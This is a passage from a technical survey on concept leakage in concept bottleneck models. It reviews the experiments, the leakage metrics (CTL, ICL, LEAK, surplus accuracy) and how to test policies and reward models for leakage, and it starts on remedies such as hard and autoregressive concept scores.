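With joint training, a single concept score was almost as good as ten, and it hardly mattered which concept it was. The encoder had evidently put its estimate of the severity into whatever score was available. Margeloiu and colleagues' sequential models did slightly better than the true values for nine of the ten concepts, although they considered sequential training free of this problem. Their result fits the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in sequential models soon afterwards.

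On the bird photographs, Margeloiu and colleagues used *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each input affects a network's output, to see which concepts mattered for each species. They compared the maps with those of a head that received the true concepts. Agreement, measured by R² (1 is perfect), was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. Someone reading the joint model's explanations would therefore often be wrong about which concepts distinguish the species.

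Parisini and colleagues found that this kind of leakage fell as the weight λ on the concept loss rose, then leveled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, the models began to fail at the task or leak more again. Models that passed on logits leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less.

### A decision head that is too simple

Designers often choose a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores, because people can read its weights. But if the output depends on the concepts in a way that no weighted sum can express, the encoder can compensate by distorting the scores.

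Suppose the output should be "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of two yes-or-no values can compute this. A jointly trained encoder could make it possible by producing these scores:

| Concepts present | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | no |
| Only the first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | yes |
| Only the second | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 | yes |
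| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | no |

The head now only has to check whether the sum exceeds 1.2. Every score still rounds to the correct label, but the score for the first concept also reveals whether the second is present. The list of concepts is complete, and the information leaks only because the head can't combine the concepts itself.

Parisini and colleagues tested linear heads on three artificial datasets, each with one output that a weighted sum could express and one that it couldn't. In seven of nine comparisons, the models leaked more when the head was too simple to express the output, and a large λ usually didn't offset this. Using a head that is easy to interpret can therefore make the concept scores less trustworthy.

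### Extra nodes, decorrelation and hard scores

Mahinpei and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, including adding an unlabeled node to the bottleneck in the hope that it would capture the missing concept and keep that information out of the named scores. In the task with x, y and z, the named scores still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, compared with about 0.75 without the extra node. The extra node predicted z with an average AUC of 0.4, and the results varied widely between runs. They conclude that it did not reliably capture the missing concept. The average is hard to interpret, though, because an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. A node that encoded z perfectly but reversed its sign in half the runs would average 0.5. The leakage that remained in the named scores is stronger evidence against this remedy.

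Another approach, *concept whitening*, forces the parts of the model that represent different concepts to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to a model that identified whether a digit from 1 to 6 was below 4. They aligned one part of the representation with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". The model passed the usual tests of purity, but a small network could still predict any of the three concepts from any single part with more than 95 percent accuracy, a large improvement on the roughly 83 percent achieved by always answering "no".

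Decorrelation failed here for two reasons. First, zero correlation rules out only linear relationships. If A is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then A and A² are uncorrelated, although A determines A². Second, the purity tests summarized each part of the representation in one number, while the rest of the model received a grid of numbers. The extra information also made the head's weights misleading. They were 0.874 for "is a 1" and 0.056 for "is a 2", although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

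Rounding worked in the digit test, where all the hard scores were the same. To test whether it works in general, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. Each was a random weighted sum of an image's pixels, labeled "yes" below a random threshold and "no" above it. The task was to tell odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard scores | Accuracy from soft scores |
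|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 78% | 90% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

The head was right 72 percent of the time with only five meaningless yes-or-no answers. This shows that a long list of concepts can support good predictions even if none of the names means anything. It isn't leakage in the strict sense if the hard scores match their labels, because the labels carry the information. Hard scores can leak in that sense when their errors follow a pattern. For example, if an encoder wrongly answers "yes" to "is a 4" mostly for 9s, those errors help identify odd digits.

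*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves why soft scores for random concepts work so well. If a linear head can separate the classes using a d-dimensional representation, it can very probably still separate them using random concept scores, once the number of concepts is large enough in proportion to d. Intuitively, d different weighted sums of d numbers are normally enough to recover all the numbers. Adding concepts to make a list more complete therefore also gives the head more of the raw input.

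### Concept embeddings and side channels

Some models give each concept far more room than a single score. In Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, the encoder computes two lists of numbers, or vectors, for every concept i: ĉᵢ⁺ for when the concept is present and ĉᵢ⁻ for when it is absent. It also computes a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and passes a mixture to the head:

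ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 but an expert knows the wings are white, the expert sets the probability to 1, and the head receives only ĉᵢ⁺.

The concept loss compares only the probability with the label, but the head receives the vectors, which have 16 numbers for each of the 112 bird concepts, or 1,792 in total. Both of a concept's vectors depend on the input, so two birds can each have a probability near 1 for "white wings" and still have quite different vectors for it. An intervention chooses between the two vectors but doesn't remove the other information in them.

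In experiments, the vectors did hold extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated that the vectors' information about the input kept growing throughout training, whereas ordinary bottleneck models discarded some of theirs. The vectors for "white wings" also grouped birds by species, and a linear model used the vectors for 28 bird concepts to predict the other 84 with 94 percent accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this accuracy as a sign that the model learned meaningful concepts. Some of it is legitimate because bird attributes are correlated, but any accuracy beyond what those correlations explain is inter-concept leakage.

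Parisini and colleagues are more critical, pointing out that these models are about as accurate on the birds with 90 percent of the concepts removed, which suggests that the predictions depend little on the concept list. They also found that a larger λ made the vectors more informative about *other* concepts, the opposite of its effect on single scores. *Measuring What Matters* found roughly twice as much leakage in a concept embedding model as in a plain bottleneck, though this result comes from a single training run.

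Interventions can also look better than they should. During training, concept embedding models sometimes receive the true concept values so that they learn to respond to corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that, in two of five datasets, the vector for the correct concept value then carried more information about the output than the vector for the wrong one, which they call *alignment leakage*. Part of the improvement from a correction can therefore come from selecting the more informative vector rather than from the head using the concept properly.

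Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat these vectors as a side channel. They tested several models with side channels, including one that had to add two handwritten digits. Its concepts were the digits, so they contained all the information it needed. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel, even when their heads were flexible enough to add the digits. The task loss is the same whichever path the information takes, so ordinary training doesn't favor the path through the named concepts. When the head is simple, training also encourages use of the side channel, because the side channel can supply combinations of concepts that the head can't compute.

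### Encoders that respond to the wrong part of the input

A concept score can match its label and still depend on the wrong evidence. When Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which pixels affected each bird concept, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. Independent models had the same problem, so training on the final output was not the cause. The maps are uncertain evidence, however, because Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

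Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of images. A concept has *locality* if part of the input is enough to determine it, as a bird's tail determines the tail's color. They measured how far a concept's score moved when they covered the body part it referred to, and when they covered unrelated parts. In the bird images, covering the relevant part changed the score by 0.113 on average, and covering unrelated parts changed it by almost as much, 0.107. In photographs of everyday objects, the two changes differed more, at 0.144 and 0.095.

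The bird dataset probably explains much of this. In Koh and colleagues' version, every bird of a species has the same concept labels. An encoder can therefore recognize the species from the head and body and give the matching tail color without using the tail. Raman and colleagues prove that if a concept correlates strongly enough with others, an encoder can score it accurately from those others alone.

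Correlation explains only part of this. Raman and colleagues also built artificial images in which the shape in one position was independent of the shapes elsewhere. All their encoders scored the concepts perfectly. The researchers then searched for changes to the rest of the image that would move a concept's score as far as possible. The average shift was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than 0.9 for encoders with seven layers. Such changes may never occur in practice. In a test using only real examples from the dataset, encoders trained on more varied combinations of concepts did much better.

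Raman and colleagues call their hostile test "locality leakage", but they distinguish it from concept leakage. An encoder that infers tail color from an animal's head can produce a score that contains nothing beyond the concept label. That score will be wrong when the usual correlation breaks down, but it doesn't give the model's output head extra information. The two problems can occur together, because an encoder that responds to the whole image has more information it could leak.

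### Which causes apply to policies and reward models

None of these experiments used a policy or a reward model, so what follows is reasoning from the classifier results.

Most of these causes probably apply at once to reward models trained on people's preferences. Their scores are usually soft, and a list of ten or twenty concepts is unlikely to cover everything people like in a reply. Training on comparisons may also encourage leakage. Suppose two replies have the same label for every concept, but people prefer the longer one. If the scores contain only the information in the labels, both replies get the same reward and the loss is 0.69. Joint training can lower the loss by giving the longer reply slightly higher concept scores. If this raises its reward by 0.4, the loss falls to 0.51. CB-RM uses joint training, but its labels record degrees of preference, which should make exact ties less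 common.

The weighted sum in CB-RM and ArmoRM may also be too simple. People may consider a wrong answer worthless however readable it is, but the sum adds the same amount for readability whether the answer is right or wrong. A jointly trained encoder could compensate by lowering the readability score of wrong answers, and that score would then leak information about correctness. This can't happen in the last stage of ArmoRM's training or in the training of compositional preference models, because the concept scores are already fixed.

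Among policies, the risk depends more on the design. SCoBots use fixed formulas, so almost none of these causes apply to them. For LICORICE, the most likely remaining causes are patterned errors and encoders that respond to the wrong part of the screen. Grupen's policies combine continuous scores with joint training and use PPO, which normally trains an estimate of future reward alongside the policy. If that estimate depends on the same concept scores, training can push the scores to encode anything that helps predict future reward, including information that doesn't affect the next action.

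Missing concepts are harder to notice in a policy, because something irrelevant now may matter many moves later. The policy's own behavior could also make the encoder worse. As an agent improves, it tends to visit a narrower range of situations, so the encoder is exposed to fewer combinations of concepts. Raman and colleagues found encoders less reliable under this condition. In ordinary Pong, for example, an encoder could score the enemy paddle's height almost perfectly from the ball's position. Someone reading the policy would then conclude that it follows the enemy, when it actually follows the ball.

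## Testing a model for leakage

Most tests for leakage compare a model's concept scores with true concept values, so a tester first needs labeled examples that the model did not train on. Researchers developed nearly all of these tests on image classifiers and artificial data, so the claim that they also work on policies and reward models is mostly an inference.

### Concept accuracy

The easiest test is to check how often the rounded scores match the labels. This is useful for finding concepts that the encoder gets wrong, but it can't find leakage in soft scores, because rounding removes the part of the score that holds the extra information.

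Parisini and colleagues show this with pairs of models that look the same by ordinary measures. The last column shows how much worse each model's head performs on true concept values than a head trained on those values.

| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
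| | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Images of simple shapes | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |

AUC is a finer measure than accuracy because it depends on how the scores rank the examples, but it was also nearly identical within each pair. An encoder can rearrange the scores of the "yes" cases in any way without changing the AUC, as long as they all stay above the scores of the "no" cases.

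### Substituting true values

The next test replaces every concept score with its true value, leaves the decision head unchanged and measures performance again. If the head relied on extra information in the scores, this removes it and performance should fall. Replacing all the scores at once takes a single pass through the test examples. Replacing them one at a time shows which concepts matter, but it takes longer and the result depends on the order.

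Parisini and colleagues summarize the outcome in an intervention score,

S = A_ref − A_true,

where A_true is the accuracy of the model's own head on true concept values, and A_ref is the accuracy of a head of the same kind trained on those values. The comparison with A_ref avoids blaming leakage for errors that any such head would make. They argue that poor performance under this test always means leakage, but that good performance doesn't rule it out.

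Replacing the encoder's predicted concepts with the true labels corrects the encoder's mistakes and also removes leaked information, so the tester sees only the net effect on accuracy. If the corrections add six points and the loss of leaked information subtracts five, accuracy rises by one point even though the model was relying on leakage.

A model can perform worse when its concept scores are replaced with the true values even if nothing has leaked. Suppose the encoder of a Pong policy always places the ball five pixels too high, and the head has learned to aim five pixels lower than the score. Given the true position, the head aims too low and the paddle misses. But the wrong score contained exactly the same information as the true one, so there was no leakage. A similar problem can arise with yes-or-no concepts if the encoder's scores always lie between 0.2 and 0.8, because the head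 has never received a 0 or a 1. Checking the scores against the labels first will reveal both problems.

A less disruptive version replaces each score with the average score that the model gives to examples with the same label. In the politeness example from the opening section, 0.9 and 0.8 would both become 0.85, and 0.2 and 0.1 would both become 0.15. The head then receives values close to those it was trained on but can no longer distinguish long replies from short ones. Researchers would need to validate this version on models with known leakage before relying on it.

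Grupen ran the standard test on a team of concept bottleneck policies in Clean Up, a game in which agents gather apples and clear pollution. The test replaced all of each agent's concept scores with true values from the simulator at every step. Over 100 episodes for each of five training runs, the average reward fell very slightly. Grupen concludes that there was some leakage but that the agents' scores mostly represented the true concepts.

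The small fall shows that the agents could still play well without any extra information, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how much of that information the scores contained. Correcting errors may have offset part of the loss, and the average reward in a game may not change much when an agent takes a few different actions.

In the robot tag games described earlier, the same substitution greatly raised the five-concept policy's win rate. This doesn't rule out leakage either, because the policy's encoders made so many errors on real robots that the benefit of correcting them would have hidden a moderate loss from removing leaked information.

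### Comparing accuracy with a ceiling

If a model predicts better than anyone could from the true concepts alone, its scores must contain something else. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as this surplus accuracy,

Λ = max(A_model − A_optimal, 0),

where A_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses true concept values. They trained a standard bottleneck model on four image tasks:

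| Task | Accuracy from true concepts | Accuracy of bottleneck model | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 60.0% | 91.2% | 31.2 points |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 100% | 92.0% | 0 |
| Bird species, 112 concepts | 100% | 73.8% | 0 |
| Smiling faces, 7 concepts | 84.5% | 79.3% | 0 |

The first row is clear evidence of leakage. The eight concepts are categories such as "tops" and "shoes", which don't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. They sort ten equally common types of clothing into six groups, and the best guess in each group gets one type right, so accuracy from the concepts alone can't exceed 60%. The model exceeded that limit by 31 points.

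The zeros are much weaker evidence, because when the true concepts completely determine the output, the ceiling is 100 percent and no model can exceed it, however much its scores leak. The test therefore works best when the concept list is incomplete.

The intervention score S also would not reflect a large fall in accuracy in the eight-concept clothing model. The model's accuracy fell from 91 percent to about 60 as Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced more of its concept scores with true values. But a head trained on true values also reaches 60 percent, so S would be close to zero. Someone testing a model with an incomplete concept list should report the fall in accuracy as well as S.

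Kalampalikis and colleagues estimated the ceiling with linear classifiers, which can fall short of the best possible accuracy and so create a false surplus. With a few yes-or-no concepts, a tester can instead group the examples by their combination of labels and predict the most common output in each group. With 112 concepts, most groups would contain too few examples, so a flexible classifier checked on fresh data is better.

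The test doesn't apply to a model with a side channel, since it can exceed the ceiling without any leakage in its concept scores.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* extends the comparison to parts of the concept list. The result is a score called LEAK, which a tester computes in four steps:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the output, weakest first.
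2. Train one linear classifier to predict the output from the true labels of the first ℓ concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts.
3. Measure both by F1, a kind of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, and record how far the classifier with the model's scores is ahead. If it is behind, record zero.
4. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k, average the gaps, and divide by the largest average that was possible.

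As a formula,

LEAK = (1 / kZ) · Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 from true labels. Suppose there are two concepts. The true label of the weaker one gives an F1 of 0.50, and both labels give 0.90. The model's scores give 0.80 and 0.95. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.05, with an average of 0.175. The true labels average 0.70, so Z is 0.30 and LEAK is 0.175 / 0.30 = 0.58.

The ranking makes LEAK useful even when the full list of concepts is complete. A few concepts weakly related to the output should predict it badly, so if their scores predict it well, the scores contain information beyond those concepts. Standard bottleneck models had a LEAK of 0.18 on images of simple objects, 0.41 on celebrity faces and 0.10 on birds. On the object images, the standard model's concept scores and predictions were both nearly perfect.

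On the bird data, three models that learned their concepts from a vision-language model had much less accurate concept scores than the standard model, but their LEAK was only 0.01 or 0.02. The accuracy of a model's concepts therefore doesn't show whether the model leaks.

The average can hide differences in how leakage is spread across concepts. On the faces, the standard model and one of the others had almost the same LEAK, at 0.41 and 0.42. Most of the standard model's leakage came from a few concepts, including "big lips" and "bald", whereas the other model leaked a little through every concept. Plotting the gap for each ℓ shows this difference.

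LEAK can also miss information that a linear classifier can't extract, as the paper notes. A low value is therefore weak evidence that a model with a more flexible head doesn't leak.

### Measuring the extra information

Information theory offers a more direct test. Instead of training a classifier and looking at its accuracy, the tester estimates how many bits the score carries about the output and subtracts what the true label carries. Parisini and colleagues define *concepts-task leakage* (CTL) for concept i as

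CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

As before, Cᵢ is the true label, Ĉᵢ the score and Y the output. Dividing by H(Y), the uncertainty about the output, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

To see how this works, take 1,000 replies that people have either approved or rejected. Half are polite, half are approved, and politeness has nothing to do with approval. A model gives them these politeness scores:

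| Score | True label | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | polite | 225 | 25 |
| 0.6 | polite | 25 | 225 |
| 0.4 | not polite | 225 | 25 |
| 0.1 | not polite | 25 | 225 |

Rounding gives the correct label every time, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. Before seeing anything about a reply, a person has one bit of uncertainty about whether it was approved. The label doesn't help, since polite and impolite replies are each approved half the time, so it carries 0 bits. But the score gives the answer with 90 percent reliability, because within each label the higher score usually means approval. The remaining uncertainty is

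−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The score therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about approval, and CTL is 0.53. A linear classifier would understate the leakage because it can only set one threshold on the score, which gives at most 70 percent accuracy, while a flexible head gets 90 percent.

For leakage between concepts, Parisini and colleagues define *interconcept leakage* (ICL) as

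ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures whether two concept scores share more information than the two true labels do. It doesn't compare a score with the other concept's label, so a shared cue can raise it. If the "honest" and "readable" scores both encode length, their ICL may be high even if neither score contains information about the other concept's label. A high ICL is still worth knowing about, but the tester needs further checks to find out what the scores share.

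Averaging CTL over all concepts and ICL over all pairs gives two numbers for the whole model. Parisini and colleagues call one model leakier than another if both numbers are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one is higher and the other lower, their rule doesn't rank the two models. The values for single concepts show which scores are riskiest to correct.

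With four possible scores, mutual information can be calculated by counting. For continuous scores, Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger (KSG) estimator. For each example, it measures the distance to the third-nearest neighbor using both quantities together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each quantity alone. The counts are lower when the quantities are closely related, because fewer examples are close on one quantity but not the other.

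A tester can check such an estimate by shuffling the scores among examples that have the same label. This preserves the information in the label but removes any connection between the output and the differences within each label. Any excess that remains in the estimate after the shuffle is an artifact.

ICL values from different papers may not be comparable. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same two measures to multimodal models. It divides both parts of ICL by the entropy of the scores, whereas Parisini and colleagues divide the second part by the entropy of the labels. The entropy of a continuous score also depends on how finely the score is measured.

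### The evidence against the older impurity scores

An earlier measure, the *Oracle Impurity Score* (OIS), uses a small network for each ordered pair of concepts to predict one concept's true label from the other's score, then compares those predictions with ones made from true labels. The bird dataset would need 12,432 such networks. The related *Niche Impurity Score* (NIS) measures information about a concept in groups of other concepts' scores.

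Parisini and colleagues found problems with both OIS and NIS. Models with hard scores and independent training should have little or no leakage, and their CTL and ICL were close to zero. But their OIS was about as high as that of soft models that leaked heavily. OIS also varied so much when they recomputed it for the same model that it could not reliably tell a leaky model from a better one. NIS was high for every hard model, and it tended to be lower for models that leaked more.

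The comparison assumes that hard models don't leak at all, although the 2021 experiments with random concepts suggest that patterned errors can carry some information. Such leakage might explain part of the OIS values, but not why OIS fails to separate hard models from very leaky ones.

They also tested whether the scores predict what happens when true concept values replace a model's own. Across more than 500 soft and logit models on eight datasets, two of them consisting of real photographs, CTL and ICL correlated strongly with the intervention score, and more strongly than OIS did. This is good evidence that CTL and ICL predict harm from corrections, but weaker evidence that they detect all leakage, because the benchmark misses some of it, as the clothing model shows.

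Results in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* are consistent with part of this criticism. On the images of simple objects, four models had an OIS of 0.15 or 0.16, while their LEAK ranged from 0.06 to 0.81. OIS measures only information about other concepts, so it can miss leakage about the output.

### Measuring all the scores together

The leakage measure of Makonnen and colleagues, introduced in the opening section, covers all the scores at once:

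I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage with two classifiers. One predicts the output from the true labels, and the other from the labels and the scores. For each classifier, they average −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct output on each test example. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two averages. If the average is 1.00 bit without the scores and 0.47 bits with them, the estimate is 0.53 bits. This only works if the probabilities are realistic, so they first adjust each classifier's confidence to match how often it is right.

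The tests used artificial data in which the leakage could be raised or lowered in 30 steps, with 500 to 10,000 examples and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage did. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though an amount of information can't be negative. A simple neural network did well when there was little noise.

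These experiments checked that the estimate moved in the right direction, not that it matched a known number of bits. The method is therefore safer for comparing models than for reporting an absolute amount of leakage. In a preliminary test on jointly trained bottleneck models, also with artificial data, the estimate fell as λ rose, as expected.

CTL evaluates one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only in a combination of scores. It can also miss leakage in an inaccurate score, because the information lost through errors cancels out the information gained through leakage. The method of Makonnen and colleagues avoids both problems, but its result is always zero when the true concepts determine the output.

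Two small models show how much the choice of test matters. One is the politeness model above, with a head that approves replies scored 0.9 or 0.4. The other is the model from the previous section that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. We assume its four combinations of concepts are equally common.

| Test | Politeness model | "Exactly one" model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% |
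| Task accuracy with own scores | 90% | 100% |
| Task accuracy with true values | 50% | 25% |
| Surplus accuracy | 40 points | 0 |
| CTL | 0.53 | 1 |
| ICL | not applicable | 1 |
| I(Y; Ĉ \| C) | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

In the "exactly one" model, each score identifies the values of both concepts and therefore the output, so CTL and ICL are both at their maximum. Surplus accuracy and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues are both zero because the concept list is complete. Someone who used only those two tests would miss the leakage, even though the model's accuracy drops to 25 percent when a person corrects its scores.

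### What the head actually receives

A tester should measure the numbers that reach the decision head, which aren't always the ones shown to people. In concept embedding models, for example, people see probabilities but the head receives vectors. As Parisini and colleagues raised λ, leakage between concepts fell in the probabilities but rose in the vectors, so testing only the probabilities would have suggested that the model was improving.

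The vectors need a different procedure because estimates of mutual information depend on how many numbers a vector contains. Subtracting the value for a single yes-or-no label from the value for a 16-number vector would mix leakage with this bias. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare vectors across models without subtracting the label value. Substituting true values isn't a safe test for these models either, because it leaves extra information in the vectors.

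A low leakage score is not useful if the head doesn't use the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, a plain bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052, while the architecture that bypassed its concepts had 0.002. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the concept scores alone can't show whether a model will respond well to interventions, because that also depends on the head. Changing the concept scores and checking that the output responds is an easy way to detect a head that ignores them.

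### Testing a policy

For a policy trained in a simulator, true concept values are usually easy to get. The tester runs the policy and saves the observation, concept scores, true concept values, action and reward at each step. Adding states from other policies or altered versions of the game helps, because two concepts that always go together in normal play may not do so in these states.

A tester can replace the scores with true values in two ways. In a replay test, the tester feeds the true values to the head on recorded states and counts how often the action changes. This isolates the effect on single decisions, but some of the changed actions may not matter. In a live test like Grupen's, the policy plays whole games with true values. This shows the effect on reward, but one different action can lead the policy into states it has never seen, so a small problem can have a large effect.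 Running both tests helps to distinguish changes that don't matter from small problems that have large effects.

The tester estimates a ceiling by training a policy directly on the true concepts. LICORICE's evaluation includes this comparison, and none of its policies earned more than the ones with true concepts. But reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best policy, so a small surplus may be luck, and the tester needs several training runs. Another option is to retrain the model while preventing the reward from influencing the encoder. Grupen took the similar rewards in the simplest kitchen as a sign that joint training gave no unfair advantage, but that kitchen didn't require the agents to cooperate, so the result might differ in a harder one.

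CTL needs a correct output Y, which a policy doesn't have. One substitute is the action that a strong unrestricted agent would take in the same state. Another is the total reward received after that state, which could reveal leakage that helps the model predict future reward but doesn't change its next action. The reward should come from a fixed policy, since otherwise it also reflects differences in how policies act.

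A simpler check is to group recorded states that have the same true concept values and compare the policy's action probabilities within each group. If the head receives only concept scores and those scores match the true values exactly, the probabilities must be the same throughout the group. If they vary, the head is responding to encoder errors or to extra information. Checking whether the probabilities vary with a suspected cue, such as the position of an object that isn't on the concept list, can help distinguish the two. If the policy has memory, the states in each group must also have matching recent histories.

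Recorded states aren't independent examples, because consecutive frames of a game are almost identical. The KSG estimator uses close neighbors, which would often be consecutive frames of the same game, and this would make unrelated quantities look connected. The tester should space out the frames and, when training classifiers, assign each game entirely to the training or the test data.

### Testing a reward model

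No simulator can measure how helpful a reply really is. The closest substitute is a new set of concept labels from people who didn't provide the training labels and don't know which reply was preferred. They should judge each concept separately, to limit the halo effect. These tests still can't reveal a bias that the new labelers share with the original ones.

The scale of the labels also matters. If the only labels are "helpful" and "not helpful", a score that correctly distinguishes fairly helpful replies from very helpful ones will appear to leak. Ratings on a finer scale reduce this problem. To get a baseline, the tester can have two groups label the same replies, treat one group's ratings as the model's scores, and calculate CTL against the other group's ratings. The model's CTL should be clearly higher than this baseline to count as evidence of leakage.

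For a model trained on comparisons, Y can indicate which of two replies people preferred. The tester puts each pair in random order, so each position wins about half the time and H(Y) is about one bit. The tester then uses the difference between the two replies' scores as Ĉ and the difference between their labels as C.

To find the ceiling, the tester trains a flexible classifier to predict the preferred reply from the new concept labels alone. If the reward model does better than this classifier on fresh pairs, its scores or some other path must carry extra information. As with policies, a weak classifier can make the ceiling too low, and so can noisy labels. The test would be useless on the preference data for CB-RM because the concept list there is complete by construction.

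Substituting true values is difficult when the scores have no fixed scale, as in CB-RM. For yes-or-no concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues substitute the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's own scores. Substituting the average score of replies with the same label would work for ratings too. With either method, the result depends partly on the values the tester chooses, so a fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of leakage than it would be with true values.

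If the tester already suspects a particular cue, a narrower test takes less work and needs only a few hundred labels on one concept. For example, the tester can take replies that people rated equally helpful and check whether the longer ones get higher helpfulness scores. If so, the score contains information about length. The tester can then pad a reply without adding content to see whether the reward responds to that information.

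When a model discovers its own features, as SARM does, a tester has to write a definition of each feature and get new labels before comparing the model's scores with them. Even then, a mismatch may mean only that the definition was wrong.

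## Reducing leakage

The oldest remedy for leakage combines yes-or-no scores with independent training. Rounding leaves each score little room for extra information, and independent training removes the training pressure to encode or use it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that patterned errors can still carry some information. The main drawback is lost accuracy, and most later remedies try either to recover it or to limit leakage while keeping soft scores.

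### Hard scores without the loss of accuracy

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) argue in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that hard models are less accurate because the concept list may be incomplete and because the encoder usually predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurry photo shows an animal with either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 50 percent. If it samples the two separately, it predicts both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter of the time.

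Their *autoregressive* encoder instead predicts the concepts in a fixed order, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. Once it has predicted "fur", it can give "scales" a very low probability. To classify an image, the model draws 200 complete sets of yes-or-no concept values, runs the decision head on each and averages the results. When a person corrects a concept, the model gives more weight to the sets whose earlier values made the corrected value likely, so the correction also affects concepts earlier in the order.

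Havasi and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs and on hospital records. For the hospital records, the output was a warning score from 0 to 15, and the concepts included "severe fever". In the table, a model's concepts count as correct only if all of them are right.

| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: output | Birds: concepts | Birds: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
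| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model almost matched the best soft model on birds and slightly beat it on the hospital records. Correcting its concepts made it more accurate, whereas the jointly trained soft models quickly got worse when theirs were corrected.

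Leakage doesn't explain all of these differences. The encoders of the soft independent model and the plain hard model both learn only from concept labels, yet the soft model's encoder got all the bird concepts right 48 percent of the time and the hard model's 68 percent. This may be because the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On birds, the hard models also had a more flexible decision head.

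The "hard" labels here are sampled from the concept scores, not rounded. If a reply has a politeness score of 0.9, about 180 of the 200 draws are "polite", compared with about 160 at a score of 0.8. A head that approves 80 percent of polite replies and 20 percent of rude ones would then give average approval rates of 74 and 68 percent. The head can't have learned to exploit this difference, because it was trained on true labels, but the difference still affects the output. Rounding each score once would remove it.

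For incomplete lists, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of 20 or 100 unnamed yes-or-no concepts. A small extra network guesses these from the named concepts, so a user can replace the side channel with the guess and get a prediction that depends on the named concepts alone. Comparing the two kinds of prediction gives an estimate of

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X),

the share of the available information about the output that the concept labels contain. If the labels carry 1.5 bits about the output, and the labels and input together carry 2, completeness is 0.75.

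When concepts were missing, the side channel made the hard model as accurate as the soft joint model. Switching it off returned the model to the accuracy it had without one, and corrections to the named concepts still worked. However, training took longer. The reported training time on the hospital records was about 8 minutes for a soft model, an hour for the autoregressive model and two and a half hours with the side channel. On the bird data, the time rose from under an hour to almost five hours.

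### Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models

Another approach keeps the soft scores but penalizes the extra information in them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ordinary training never restricts a score to information about its concept. The concept loss requires only that the label be recoverable from the score, so a score for "polite" could meet that requirement while encoding the whole input in its decimal places.

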